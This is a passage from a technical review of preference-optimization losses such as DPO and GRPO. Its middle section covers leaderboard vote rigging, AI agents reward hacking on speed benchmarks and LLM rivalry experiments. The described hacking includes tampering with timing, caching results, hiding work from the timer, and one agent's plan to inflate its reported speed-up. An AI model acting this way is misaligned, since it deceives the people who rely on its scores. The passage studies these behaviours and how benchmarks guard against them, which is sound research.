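| 7B | 10,000 | 34.7% | 47.3% | 51.3% |

GRPO reduced the smaller model's reach but greatly extended the larger one's, so group-relative training doesn't always reduce exploration. Huo and colleagues suggest that squeezing is worse in smaller models because their predictions start out more concentrated. SPS helped the smaller model in every case and the larger one in two of three.

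The size of the improvement is surprising, because the added phases last only four steps each and use a learning rate a thousand times lower than that of the GRPO phases. Each benchmark has 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points, and it would take repeated runs to confirm the smaller differences.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

If pushing down wrong answers were the main source of harm, training on nothing else should be disastrous. Zhu and colleagues tried it. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems with eight answers each, using only the wrong answers in one run and only the correct ones in another:

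| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Wrong answers, plus correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

The model trained only on its mistakes nearly matched GRPO at pass@1 and beat it at pass@256. Training only on correct answers hurt pass@256 the most. In this experiment, the loss of variety came mainly from reinforcing correct answers rather than penalizing wrong ones.

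Zhu and colleagues explain that when a model already solves most of the training problems, a penalty shifts probability to other likely tokens, many of which lead to correct answers. The penalties also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. Because the model generates its own training answers, they seldom contain very unlikely tokens, which limits squeezing.

This explanation implies that the method should fail when the model knows little about the task, since the lost probability would then go to other wrong answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found just that. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO on mathematics and on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that both models almost always failed at first:

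| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 1.5% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7% | 1.5% | 36.9% | 0.0% |
| Correct answers only | 70.3% | 24.8% | 35.7% | 13.0% |
| Both | 71.0% | 42.6% | 38.6% | 21.0% |

Even on the puzzles, which were unfamiliar to the models, penalizing wrong answers helped when training also reinforced correct ones. Adding the penalties raised Qwen's score from 24.8% to 42.6%, although the models learned nothing from penalties alone.

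Tang and colleagues also found that training on wrong answers alone made a distilled DeepSeek model worse at reasoning and eventually caused Qwen3-8B-Base to produce garbled text. They suggest that the penalties kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones dominated. When trained only on correct answers, Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working them out. Of the weightings they tried for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model did best on new problems when correct answers counted half as much as wrong ones.

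Zhu and colleagues also found that performance declined after hundreds of training steps on wrong answers alone. Including correct answers at a tenth of the weight prevented this.

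## Rankings and contests: gaining by harming rivals

The comparisons so far have been between tokens or answers from a single model. Developers and users also compare whole models and agents on leaderboards, in benchmarks and in contests, where a competitor can move up because a rival moves down. In training, the gradient lowers a rejected answer automatically, but a competitor has to find a way to lower a rival, which may take a lot of effort, be forbidden or not exist.

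### Votes that move a third model

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, is a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site ranks the models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes at once. Because only the differences between scores matter, raising one model by ten points is the same as lowering all the others by ten.

Fitting all the votes together also links models that have never been compared directly. Suppose models T and A have split 100 votes evenly, and so have models D and B. The only votes linking the two pairs are 100 on A against B, of which B won 52. B's score is log(52/48) = 0.08 above A's, so D is also 0.08 above T. Now ten more visitors vote for A over B. A has won 58 of 110 votes and leads B by log(58/52) = 0.11, so T now leads D by 0.11, even though neither T nor D has received a new vote. On a real leaderboard,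 most models have many votes against many others, so a single vote moves the scores much less.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated how a dishonest voter could exploit these links. They added votes to a copy of the public record, which holds about 1.7 million votes on 129 models. One strategy was to vote dishonestly only in battles that included the target model, which are about 1% of battles because the site has over 190 models. The other was to vote dishonestly in every battle, choosing whichever vote most increased the target's margin over the model one place above it. Lowering that model's score by one point increases the margin as much as raising the target's score by one point.

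In the main test, the voter knew which models were in each battle and cast 20,000 votes. The target model rose by about four places on average when the voter rigged only the battles that included it, and by about ten when the voter rigged all battles. In one demonstration, Microsoft's Phi-3-small rose 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it by only one. Min and colleagues report that some gains took only hundreds of votes.

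They also reduced how often the target appeared in battles:

| Target's appearances, relative to the normal rate | Places gained by rigging only its own battles | Places gained by rigging every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 9 |
| 50% | 3 | 8 |
| 30% | 2 | 6 |
| None | 0 | 5 |

Even when nobody voted on the target at all, it rose five places purely through votes on other models.

A more realistic simulation used 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, and the voter sometimes mistook one model for another. The average gain was five places for a voter with access to past votes and three for one who saw only the public scores. Adding as many as 100,000 honest votes from other people reduced the average gain by only about one place.

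The number of places gained depends on how close the models' scores are. In the test with fewer appearances, the target started in 92nd place, where many models probably had similar scores and a small change could move it past several of them. We therefore can't infer from these gains how easily someone could move a model into first place.

### Defending a leaderboard

When Min and colleagues wrote their paper, Chatbot Arena's operators already looked for bots and unusual voting patterns. They also discarded votes if an answer revealed which model had written it, and offered rankings that adjust for the length and style of answers. Min and colleagues told the operators about the weakness in September 2024 and then tested further defences in simulation.

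Suspending accounts that repeatedly cast the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy, even when suspension came only after 100 repetitions. Comparing each account's votes with those of ordinary users exposed some other strategies but not all. A third defence used past scores to predict the winner and discarded votes against any model with more than a 70% chance of winning, but the target still gained six or seven places.

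This filter could also distort a leaderboard with only honest votes. If model A wins 75% of the votes against model B, the filter would discard the 25% that go to B, so A would appear to win every time in the new data.

### Competing by improving one's own model

Developers who want a better rank can also improve their model. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, analyse this as a game in which each developer divides its investment between capabilities such as coding and mathematics. With $N$ developers, developer $i$ tries to maximize

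$$u_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{i,k} - \theta_{j,k}) - c_i$$

where $\theta_{i,k}$ is how good its model is at capability $k$, $w_k$ is the weight of that capability, and $c_i$ is the cost of the investment. The double sum, divided by $N-1$, is the model's average win rate against its rivals.

This payoff is almost purely relative. If every model improved by the same amount, all win rates would stay the same and the developers would have spent money for no gain. Users would still have better models, because developers in this game can't make a rival's model worse and can only invest in their own.

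The formula also shows how much a developer would gain from sabotage if it were possible. Suppose ten developers are equal on some capability. A slight improvement by one of them raises its win rate against all nine rivals, while making one rival slightly worse raises its win rate against that rival only, so the improvement helps nine times as much as an equal amount of harm. A preference pair has only one alternative, so raising the preferred response helps as much as lowering the rejected one by the same amount.

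Raman and colleagues mainly ask whether competition makes models alike. In their analysis, developers that turn investment into capability in similar ways end up with similar models, while developers with different strengths can keep specializing. In data from LM Arena and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, developers improved most in the categories where they lagged but kept some of their particular strengths. The top of the leaderboard also became more crowded. If scores are now closer together, a given number of dishonest votes could change more rankings, though Raman and colleagues didn't study manipulation.

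Competition for rank can do harm even when nobody can alter a rival's entry. Authors compete to have their pages listed first in search engines. Earlier experiments with students found that authors tend to copy whichever page ranked highest in the last round, which makes the pages more alike. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) replaced the students with language models. For each of 30 search queries, four or five models rewrote their own documents over 30 rounds, and saw how the documents had ranked in previous rounds.

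The documents lost more variety than those in the competitions between students, and the choice of language model affected the outcome more than the choice of ranking function. However, all the players in a competition were copies of the same small language model with different personas, such as an English teacher or a professional editor, which could have made their documents alike even without an incentive to copy. The loss of variety harms searchers rather than any particular rival.

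### Scores measured against a baseline

Many benchmarks score a program by how much faster it is than a reference program. With $T_{\text{base}}$ for the time the reference takes and $T_{\text{new}}$ for the new program, the speed-up is

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{base}}}{T_{\text{new}}}, \qquad \log S = \log T_{\text{base}} - \log T_{\text{new}}$$

A ratio is useful here because it lets people compare results from different machines. A computer that is half as fast doubles both times and leaves the speed-up unchanged, which is shift invariance in the logarithms of the times.

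But the ratio also rises if the reference gets slower. A program that takes 50 milliseconds is twice as fast as a reference that takes 100. If somebody slows the reference to 200 milliseconds, the ratio rises to four, although the new program hasn't changed.

An agent can also inflate the ratio by changing how the benchmark measures it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) quotes a typical reasoning trace from an agent that tampered with its evaluation. The agent planned to adjust the number of iterations to raise the reported speed-up without making the code much faster.

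Researchers can get the same advantage without tampering with anything if they compare their method with a weak one. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed machine learning methods for solving the equations of fluid flow in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (2024). Of 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 had used a weak baseline, for example one that was slower than the best available method or more accurate than it needed to be. The review doesn't establish that the researchers chose these baselines to look better. Someone who spends much longer tuning a new method than the old one will tend to produce a weak baseline without intending to.

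A baseline can also become weaker when the hardware changes. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) tested agents that rewrite programs to run faster. When they regraded the agents' portable C programs on a machine with 72 processor cores, the average speed-up was 1.6 times as large as on the original machine. The programs made better use of the cores than the baseline did. Nobody had cheated, but a reader couldn't tell from the two speed-ups alone how much of the change came from the programs and how much from the baseline.

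### Most cheating takes other forms

Slowing the baseline seems to be rare among AI agents. Thaman tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on multi-step tasks with opportunities to cheat, and they cheated in 0 to 13.9% of cases. Skipping or faking intermediate steps made up 31% of the exploits, and using leaked answers or other information from outside the task made up 24%. Tampering with the evaluation, which would include slowing a baseline, was less common than either.

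In speed benchmarks, agents have mostly faked their own program's running time. Some programs store a result and return it when the same input comes back. In an experiment by Budanaz and colleagues, one such program appeared to be 5,309 times as fast as the baseline but was only 20 times as fast on new inputs. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a benchmark for code that runs on graphics processors, lists programs that compute nothing and pass because the reference's correct output is still in memory. It also lists programs that do their work where the timer doesn't measure it, but none that slow the reference.

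Other audits found similar tricks. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) observed three kinds of exploit: running work in parallel to hide it from the timer, storing results between runs, and manipulating the test environment. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) examined extreme speed-ups by hand and traced some of them to how the benchmark measured programs.

A real speed-up in a test can also disappear in use. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had agents write faster versions of small components and then put these into complete training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking when the gain from the isolated test didn't carry over. The rate was 55% for their original agent and 32% for a version produced by several rounds of automatic improvement. Agents can also cheat on tests that involve no comparison with a baseline. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026),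 in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents prediction tasks with a shortcut hidden in the data, and the agents exploited it to raise their test score in 57.1% of runs.

Agents seldom attack the baseline, probably because they seldom have access to it. They write the new program, but a separate judge usually runs and times the baseline. Thaman deliberately used a common setup in which the grading scripts are in the same workspace as the agent's files. Hardening this setup, for instance by protecting the files that affect grading, cut the overall rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing agents' success rate on the tasks. Rates of cheating in a well-protected benchmark therefore don't indicate how often agents would slow the baseline if they could.

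### Fixing the baseline

A score needs particular care when the competitor supplies the baseline. Parallel programs are often judged by how much faster they run on many processors than on one. If the program's own time on one processor is the baseline, slow programs have an advantage:

| | One processor | 16 processors | Speed-up over itself | Speed-up over a fixed 100-second baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
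| Program A | 100 s | 10 s | 10 | 10 |
| Program B | 20 s | 4 s | 5 | 25 |

Program B is faster on any number of processors in the table, but it looks worse when each program is measured against its own baseline. Budanaz and colleagues therefore measure scaling against one fixed reference time for each task, explaining that "slow code scales well". With a fixed reference time, a competitor can improve the score only by finishing sooner.

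Scores can also be anchored to hardware limits. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the shortest time a given processor could take to do a task. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations of the relevant kind per second, so the task needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A faster measured time must come from cheating or a timing error, whatever the speed-up over the reference. *SOL-ExecBench* bases its scores on such limits. It lets good solutions become new baselines, but only after a person has reviewed them.

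### Sabotage in tournaments

Economists have studied the incentive to harm rivals in workplaces, where employees often compete for a promotion or a bonus. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, modelled a contest in which workers can both work harder and damage each other's output. In a simple version with two workers, worker 1 chooses effort $e_1$ and sabotage $s_1$, worker 2 does the same, and their outputs are

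$$q_1 = e_1 - s_2 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad q_2 = e_2 - s_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are luck. The worker with the higher output gets the larger prize. Worker 1 wins if

$$(e_1 + s_1) - (e_2 + s_2) > \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$$

Effort and sabotage enter this condition in the same way, so an hour of either that changes output by the same amount improves the chance of winning equally. Let $\Delta W$ be the gap between the two prizes and $g$ the rate at which the chance of winning rises with a small lead when the workers are level. Each worker then keeps adding effort and sabotage until the cost of one more unit equals its benefit:

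$$c'(e) = g\,\Delta W, \qquad k'(s) = g\,\Delta W$$

Here $c$ is the cost of effort and $k$ is the cost of sabotage, including any risk of punishment. A larger prize gap increases both effort and sabotage. The amount of sabotage depends on $k$, just as the effect of a preference loss depends on whether it is easier to lower one response or raise the other.

Suppose $g = 0.02$, effort costs $e^2/20$ and sabotage costs $s^2/10$. The table gives the outcome for each worker, and its last column is output minus the two costs:

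| Contest | Effort | Sabotage | Output | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 50, sabotage impossible | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Gap of 50, sabotage possible | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| Gap of 16.7, sabotage possible | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Each worker has a 50% chance of winning in all three contests, because the two workers' efforts and sabotage cancel out. Without sabotage, the best gap for the employer and workers together is 50. When sabotage is possible, a gap of 50 destroys value, and the best gap is a third as large. Lazear concluded that firms that need their workers to cooperate may have good reason to pay them more equally.

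Laboratory experiments support the main prediction. In *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2011), participants competed repeatedly for prizes and could reduce each other's output at a cost to themselves. Both effort and sabotage were higher when the prize gap was larger. Participants also sabotaged each other less when the instructions called the action "sabotage" than when they used a neutral term, which a model based only on prizes and costs wouldn't predict.

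In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2010), participants did real work, preparing letters and envelopes, and then assessed each other's output, so they could harm a rival with an unfairly low assessment. A tournament made people work harder only when such sabotage was impossible. When it was possible, they sabotaged each other more than they did without a tournament, and they worked less, probably because there is less point in working hard if a rival can undo the result. These experiments involved modest sums and artificial settings, but the participants were paid and could reduce what others earned.

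### A language model and a richer peer

Would a language model give up something to hold a rival back? Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested eight models with a point-allocation game. A model chose one of four options, each of which gave some points to itself and some to a peer. It was then told that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and could change its choice. Finally it learned which option the peer had supposedly picked, and could change again. There were four messages about who was ahead and four possible moves by the peer, which made 16 cases. With 56 pairings of the models, this came to 896 conversations for each of three payoff tables. One of the tables was:

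| Option | Own points | Peer's points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | +2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | +2 |

A model that maximizes only its own points should choose A. If it chooses B, it gets one point fewer but ends up ahead of its peer. If it chooses C or D, it loses many more points and lowers the peer's score further, without increasing its lead.

In one conversation, a Qwen 3 model started with option A and switched to option C after learning of an aggressive move by its peer. It gave up four points and cut the peer's score by eight. Ramamoorthy and colleagues interpret this as prioritizing relative position over its own gain. But option B would have given the model the same lead while giving up only one point, so the choice is better explained as punishment or a mistake than as an attempt to get ahead.

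Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the most willing to lower the peer's score, sometimes to its own detriment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B on every turn in this table and justified it on ethical grounds. Ramamoorthy and colleagues suggest that the ethical language may hide a competitive choice, yet they describe Mistral Small, which also reliably chose B and spoke of fairness, as consistently cooperative. They treat the same choice as competitive in some models and cooperative in another, so these labels are less reliable than the choices themselves.

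The descriptions of the payoff tables also contain errors. Ramamoorthy and colleagues say that the difference is constant across the options in the table above, which is true only of B, C and D. They say that in another table the model's lead grows as its points rise, but in the listed numbers the lead shrinks. The scores they report for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 match the listed numbers, so the mistake is probably in the description rather than the experiment.

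A larger problem is that nothing was at stake, since the points were hypothetical and the peer's move was only assumed in the prompt. The prompt also presented the game as a 100-point evaluation and showed the model whether it was winning. A model could reasonably conclude that its task was to finish ahead, as a person would in a board game. One could test this by instructing some models to maximize their own points and others to beat the peer. If the first group still gave up points to reduce the peer's score, the case for an envy-like preference would be much stronger.

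Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure envy in people. The models often agreed with statements about resenting a better peer, but these answers are weaker evidence of envy than the models' choices, since a model can produce envious text without acting enviously.

### A tournament in which harm did not pay

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) put agents in a longer competition. Each agent read about a news event and chose a meme to post to an online community, where it earned points called karma. Some memes were harmful, such as those that contained slurs or mocked a disability. The prompt warned that moderators might remove harmful posts.

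When agents played alone, telling them that their survival depended on earning enough raised the share of harmful choices by about 15 percentage points on average across ten models. In the tournament, ten agents played at once and could see each other's karma. Part of the final ranking was:

| Place | Model | Karma | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% |
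| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% |
| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% |
| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% |

The three agents that made the fewest harmful choices took the top three places, and the two that made the most came last. Sakib and colleagues also replaced the results of each agent's harmful posts with its average result from good, harmless memes. Nine of the ten agents would have earned more karma this way, and Gemma3-27B would have gained about 25,000.

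The result depends on the simulation's rules. Harmful memes could earn the most when moderators left them up, but moderators removed them 30% of the time, and Sakib and colleagues set the payoffs so that harmful memes were worse on average for every event. The agents didn't know these numbers. The tournament therefore shows that many agents overestimated what harmful posts would earn or failed to learn from losses. It doesn't show that harmful posts earn less in general, and the ranking might have been different with milder penalties.

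"Harm" also means something different here than in Lazear's model, because a harmful meme hurts the people it mocks rather than the other competitors. The agents affected each other's earnings mainly through a penalty for posting to the same community in the same round. An agent could have used this penalty to lower a rival's earnings, but it would have lowered its own too.

The tournament provides one test of whether rank influences behaviour. Agents with more karma than the median made harmful choices about as often as agents with less (37.2% and 37.8%), with no consistent sign that trailing agents were more desperate. But in the point-allocation game, some models changed their choices when told they were behind, possibly because every option in that game directly included the peer's score, while agents in the tournament had little to gain by responding to their rank.

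### Behaviour and training

Both studies tested finished models, so they show how those models respond to a prompt about rivals but not where the behaviour came from. A model could learn competitive behaviour from stories and games in its pretraining data, or it could be following the prompt's apparent instructions. To find out whether relative objectives contribute, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on a relative objective and another on an absolute one, then compare their choices.

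The closest evidence in these studies is Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned mainly through reinforcement learning, exploited weaknesses in the tasks in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3. But the models differ in all of their later training, not only in how their rewards were calculated, and the exploits were mostly shortcuts that harmed no rival.

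There is also reason to doubt that ordinary preference training or GRPO would teach a model to harm rivals, because neither rewards sabotage. In DPO, the rejected response is a fixed text, and training lowers its probability without the model deciding to hurt a competitor. In GRPO, the model writes each answer without seeing the others in the group, so no answer can reduce the others' rewards.

This would change if several agents trained in a shared environment and each was rewarded for its performance relative to the others. Hurting a rival would then raise an agent's reward, and training would reinforce it for the same reason that a prize gap encourages workers to sabotage each other. The competitors in the point-allocation game and the meme tournament were not trained this way.

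## Losses that hold the preferred answer up

DPO lets the preferred response become less likely because its loss doesn't change when both responses lose the same amount of log-probability. Most of the proposed remedies can therefore be sorted by whether their loss increases in that case. If it does, the loss contains an anchor.

### Testing a loss

The answer depends on how hard the loss pushes on each response. Let $w^+$ be the strength of the upward push on the preferred response and $w^-$ the strength of the downward push on the rejected one:

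$$w^+ = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}, \qquad w^- = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}$$

If both log-probabilities drop by a small amount $c$, the loss changes by $(w^+ - w^-)\,c$, where $w^+$ is the strength of the upward push on the preferred answer and $w^-$ is the strength of the downward push on the rejected one. The loss therefore increases only if the upward push is stronger. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive these weights for thirteen losses in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*. In DPO, the two weights are equal.

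Below, $u^+$ and $u^-$ are the two responses' log ratios to the reference model. In IPO, the margin has a fixed target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(u^+ - u^- - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target gap between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected answers is 5. Log ratios of +3 and −2 reach it, but so do −97 and −102, so IPO doesn't prevent the preferred answer's probability from falling. It can still limit the fall, because it stops widening the gap once the target is reached.

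SimPO drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens and $\gamma$ is a lead that the preferred response should have. An equal fall in the two averages cancels out. The effect of an equal fall in the totals depends on length. If the preferred response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, taking 100 units from each lowers the averages by 0.5 and 1.0, and the loss improves. With the lengths swapped, it would get worse. SimPO therefore has no dependable anchor either.

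### A supervised term or a floor

The simplest anchor is the loss from supervised fine-tuning, added to DPO with a weight $\lambda$:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

If both responses' log-probabilities fall by $c$, the loss now always rises by $\lambda c$. But the supervised push stays constant while DPO's push fades as the margin grows. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the upward push on the preferred response is twice the downward push on the rejected one at the start and 18 times as strong once the margin reaches 3.5, so late training is close to plain supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that CPO, a loss of this form without a reference model, often made both responses more likely.

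In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, a supervised term prevented the harm, but it can hurt performance elsewhere. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested it with ORPO, a loss that compares the odds of the two responses and originally included a supervised term. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and then trained it with ORPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's, the model's length-corrected win rate was 24.1% without the supervised term and 13.4% with it. Supervised training did help as a separate first stage.

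DPO-Positive (DPOP), from Pal and colleagues, acts only when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model:

$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[u^+ - u^- - \lambda \max(0, -u^+)\big]\Big)$$

When the preferred response is above its reference level, this loss is the same as DPO. Below that level, the upward push on the preferred response is $1 + \lambda$ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one, so an equal fall in both makes the loss worse. But with $\lambda = 5$, the preferred response can fall by 10 units and the loss still improves if the rejected one falls by more than 60. Penalizing equal falls therefore makes displacement harder but doesn't rule it out.

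### Pushing less on the rejected response

Another approach is to leave the preferred response alone and shrink the rejected response's part in the margin. DPO-Shift multiplies it by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_{\text{Shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta u^+ - f \beta u^-\big)$$

The upward push is then $1/f$ times the downward one. With $f = 0.95$, the loss passes the test only narrowly, because it still improves if the rejected response falls 6% further than the preferred one.

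*DPO-Shift* proves that, for a single training step, the changes relative to DPO in the preferred response's log-probability and in a smoothed measure of ranking accuracy are both proportional to $1 - f$. With Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback's test set, the change in log-probability was positive for 71% of pairs, and the change in ranking accuracy was negative for 82%. A smaller $f$ therefore keeps the preferred response's probability higher but separates preferred from rejected responses less well, and the paper recommends values close to 1.

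A fixed $f$ treats all pairs alike. *ACPO*, which trains vision-language models, recalculates it as training proceeds. With $r = \beta u$, it uses

$$f = \frac{r^+ - \delta\,(|y^+| + |y^-|)}{r^-}$$

which is the value at which $r^+ - f r^-$ equals a target proportional to the combined length. The experiments used $\delta = 0.1$ and kept $f$ between 0.3 and 0.95. Suppose the two responses have 100 tokens in total, so the target is 10. Rewards of +4 and −5 give 1.2, which the limit cuts to 0.95, and the push on the rejected response stays almost at full strength. At +4 and −20, $f$ falls to 0.3.

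With InternVL3-14B, DPO ended with a reward of about +2 for the preferred response and −25 for the rejected one. ACPO ended with about +10 and −20, a slightly larger margin. Accuracy on POPE, a test for imagined objects in images, was 88.5 before training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO. Under DPO, the preferred response's likelihood fell from a peak but stayed above its level under the reference model, so the fall was not likelihood displacement as Razin and colleagues define it. The 320,000 training pairs are proprietary, so the result is hard to reproduce.

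*Gradient-Gated DPO* sets the weight by how unlikely the rejected response has become, like the cooling weight for image captions described earlier:

$$f = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The rejected response keeps 99% of its weight at $s = 0.2$ but only 8% at $s = 0.05$. A second version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities instead, so that a few very unlikely tokens can trigger the gating. Gating also slows the growth of the margin inside the loss, which keeps the push on the preferred response strong for longer.

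The paper tested four models on two datasets, and gating made the preferred responses more likely in all eight combinations. The drop that gating prevents varied a lot in size, though. On Anthropic's dialogues, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred responses by 11.90 in Pythia-410M but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B.

### How much stronger the upward push must be

The test asks only whether $w^+$ exceeds $w^-$. Chen and colleagues calculate what it takes for the preferred response to hold its probability during a step. Let $G^+$ and $G^-$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters, and $\rho$ the cosine of the angle between them, which measures their overlap. Then

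$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) = w^+ \lVert G^+ \rVert^2 - w^- \rho\, \lVert G^+ \rVert \lVert G^- \rVert$$

The first term is the preferred response's own push. The second is the drag from lowering the rejected one. A similar equation holds for the rejected response. When $\rho$ is positive, which is typical, the preferred response doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise if

$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert G^- \rVert}{\lVert G^+ \rVert} \;\le\; \frac{w^+}{w^-} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert G^- \rVert}{\lVert G^+ \rVert}$$

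Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. If the overlap is 0.8 and the rejected response's gradient is twice as long as the preferred response's, the band runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio is 1, so both responses fall. DPO-Shift with $f = 0.95$ has a ratio of 1.05, which hardly changes anything; $f$ would have to be between 0.4 and 0.625 to put the ratio in the band. Above 2.5 both responses rise, which can happen when a supervised term is added.

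If the two gradients had the same length, the band would run from 0.8 to 1.25 and DPO would be inside it. This explains why a loss that fails the test sometimes does no harm. But the formula covers only one pair, and other pairs in the same batch also move the preferred response.

Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two pushes of any loss so that their ratio is $\lVert G^- \rVert / \lVert G^+ \rVert$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. Measuring the gradients exactly would be slow, so the method estimates them from the output layer and smooths the estimates over time. With calibration, training Mistral-7B took 11.4 hours instead of 11, and fully training Pythia-410M took 59 minutes instead of 50.

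Calibration raised the average score of Mistral-7B trained with DPO from 24.3% to 36.4% over six benchmarks. But most other losses averaged about 36% on the same model without calibration, and the uncalibrated DPO model got 22.7% on multiple-choice science questions, roughly what guessing would give, so calibration seems to have fixed a failed run. On Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO had worked normally, the average rose from 44.8% to 45.3%. The evidence is better for open-ended answers, where the calibrated Pythia-2.8B model won 71% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

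### Judging each response separately

Some losses give up the comparison and judge each response against its own reference level. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can learn from responses that people have marked simply as good or bad. Chen and colleagues' weights for it correspond, apart from scaling, to

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = 1 - \sigma(\beta u^+) + \sigma(\beta u^-)$$

if good and bad responses count equally. This passes the test only in part. If both responses start at the reference level and fall together, the first sigmoid loses exactly what the second one loses, and the total stays at 1. An equal fall makes the loss worse only when the preferred response is closer to its reference level than the rejected one is. The push also fades once a response is far from that level, so KTO can't easily recover a preferred response that has dropped a long way.

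Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) has a firmer anchor:

$$L_{\text{NCA}} = -\log \sigma(\beta u^+) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\beta u^+) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-\beta u^-)$$

The sum of the first two terms is lowest at $u^+ = (\log 2)/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 6.9 units above the reference level, so the preferred response has a definite target. Cal-DPO also sets targets. It adds two squared penalties to a DPO-style loss, one pulling $u^+$ towards $1/(2\beta)$ and the other pulling $u^-$ towards $-1/(2\beta)$.

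Runs A and C from the earlier example make the differences concrete. The log ratios are +10 and −25 in run A, and −30 and −65 in run C. With $\beta = 0.1$, the losses are:

| Loss | Run A | Run C |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| IPO | 900 | 900 |
| DPO with a supervised term, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 1.13 | 1.53 |
| DPOP, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.030 | 11.5 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 0.034 | 0.041 |
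| KTO, simplified | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| NCA | 1.01 | 3.07 |
| Cal-DPO | 425 | 4,825 |

The rows use different scales, so values can only be compared within a row. The DPO-Shift loss barely changes when the preferred response becomes $10^{17}$ times less likely.

### A tie with everything else

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* keeps the comparison and looks for the place where DPO loses the absolute level. It splits the loss into two parts. For one pair with margin $m = \beta(u^+ - u^-)$, the split is

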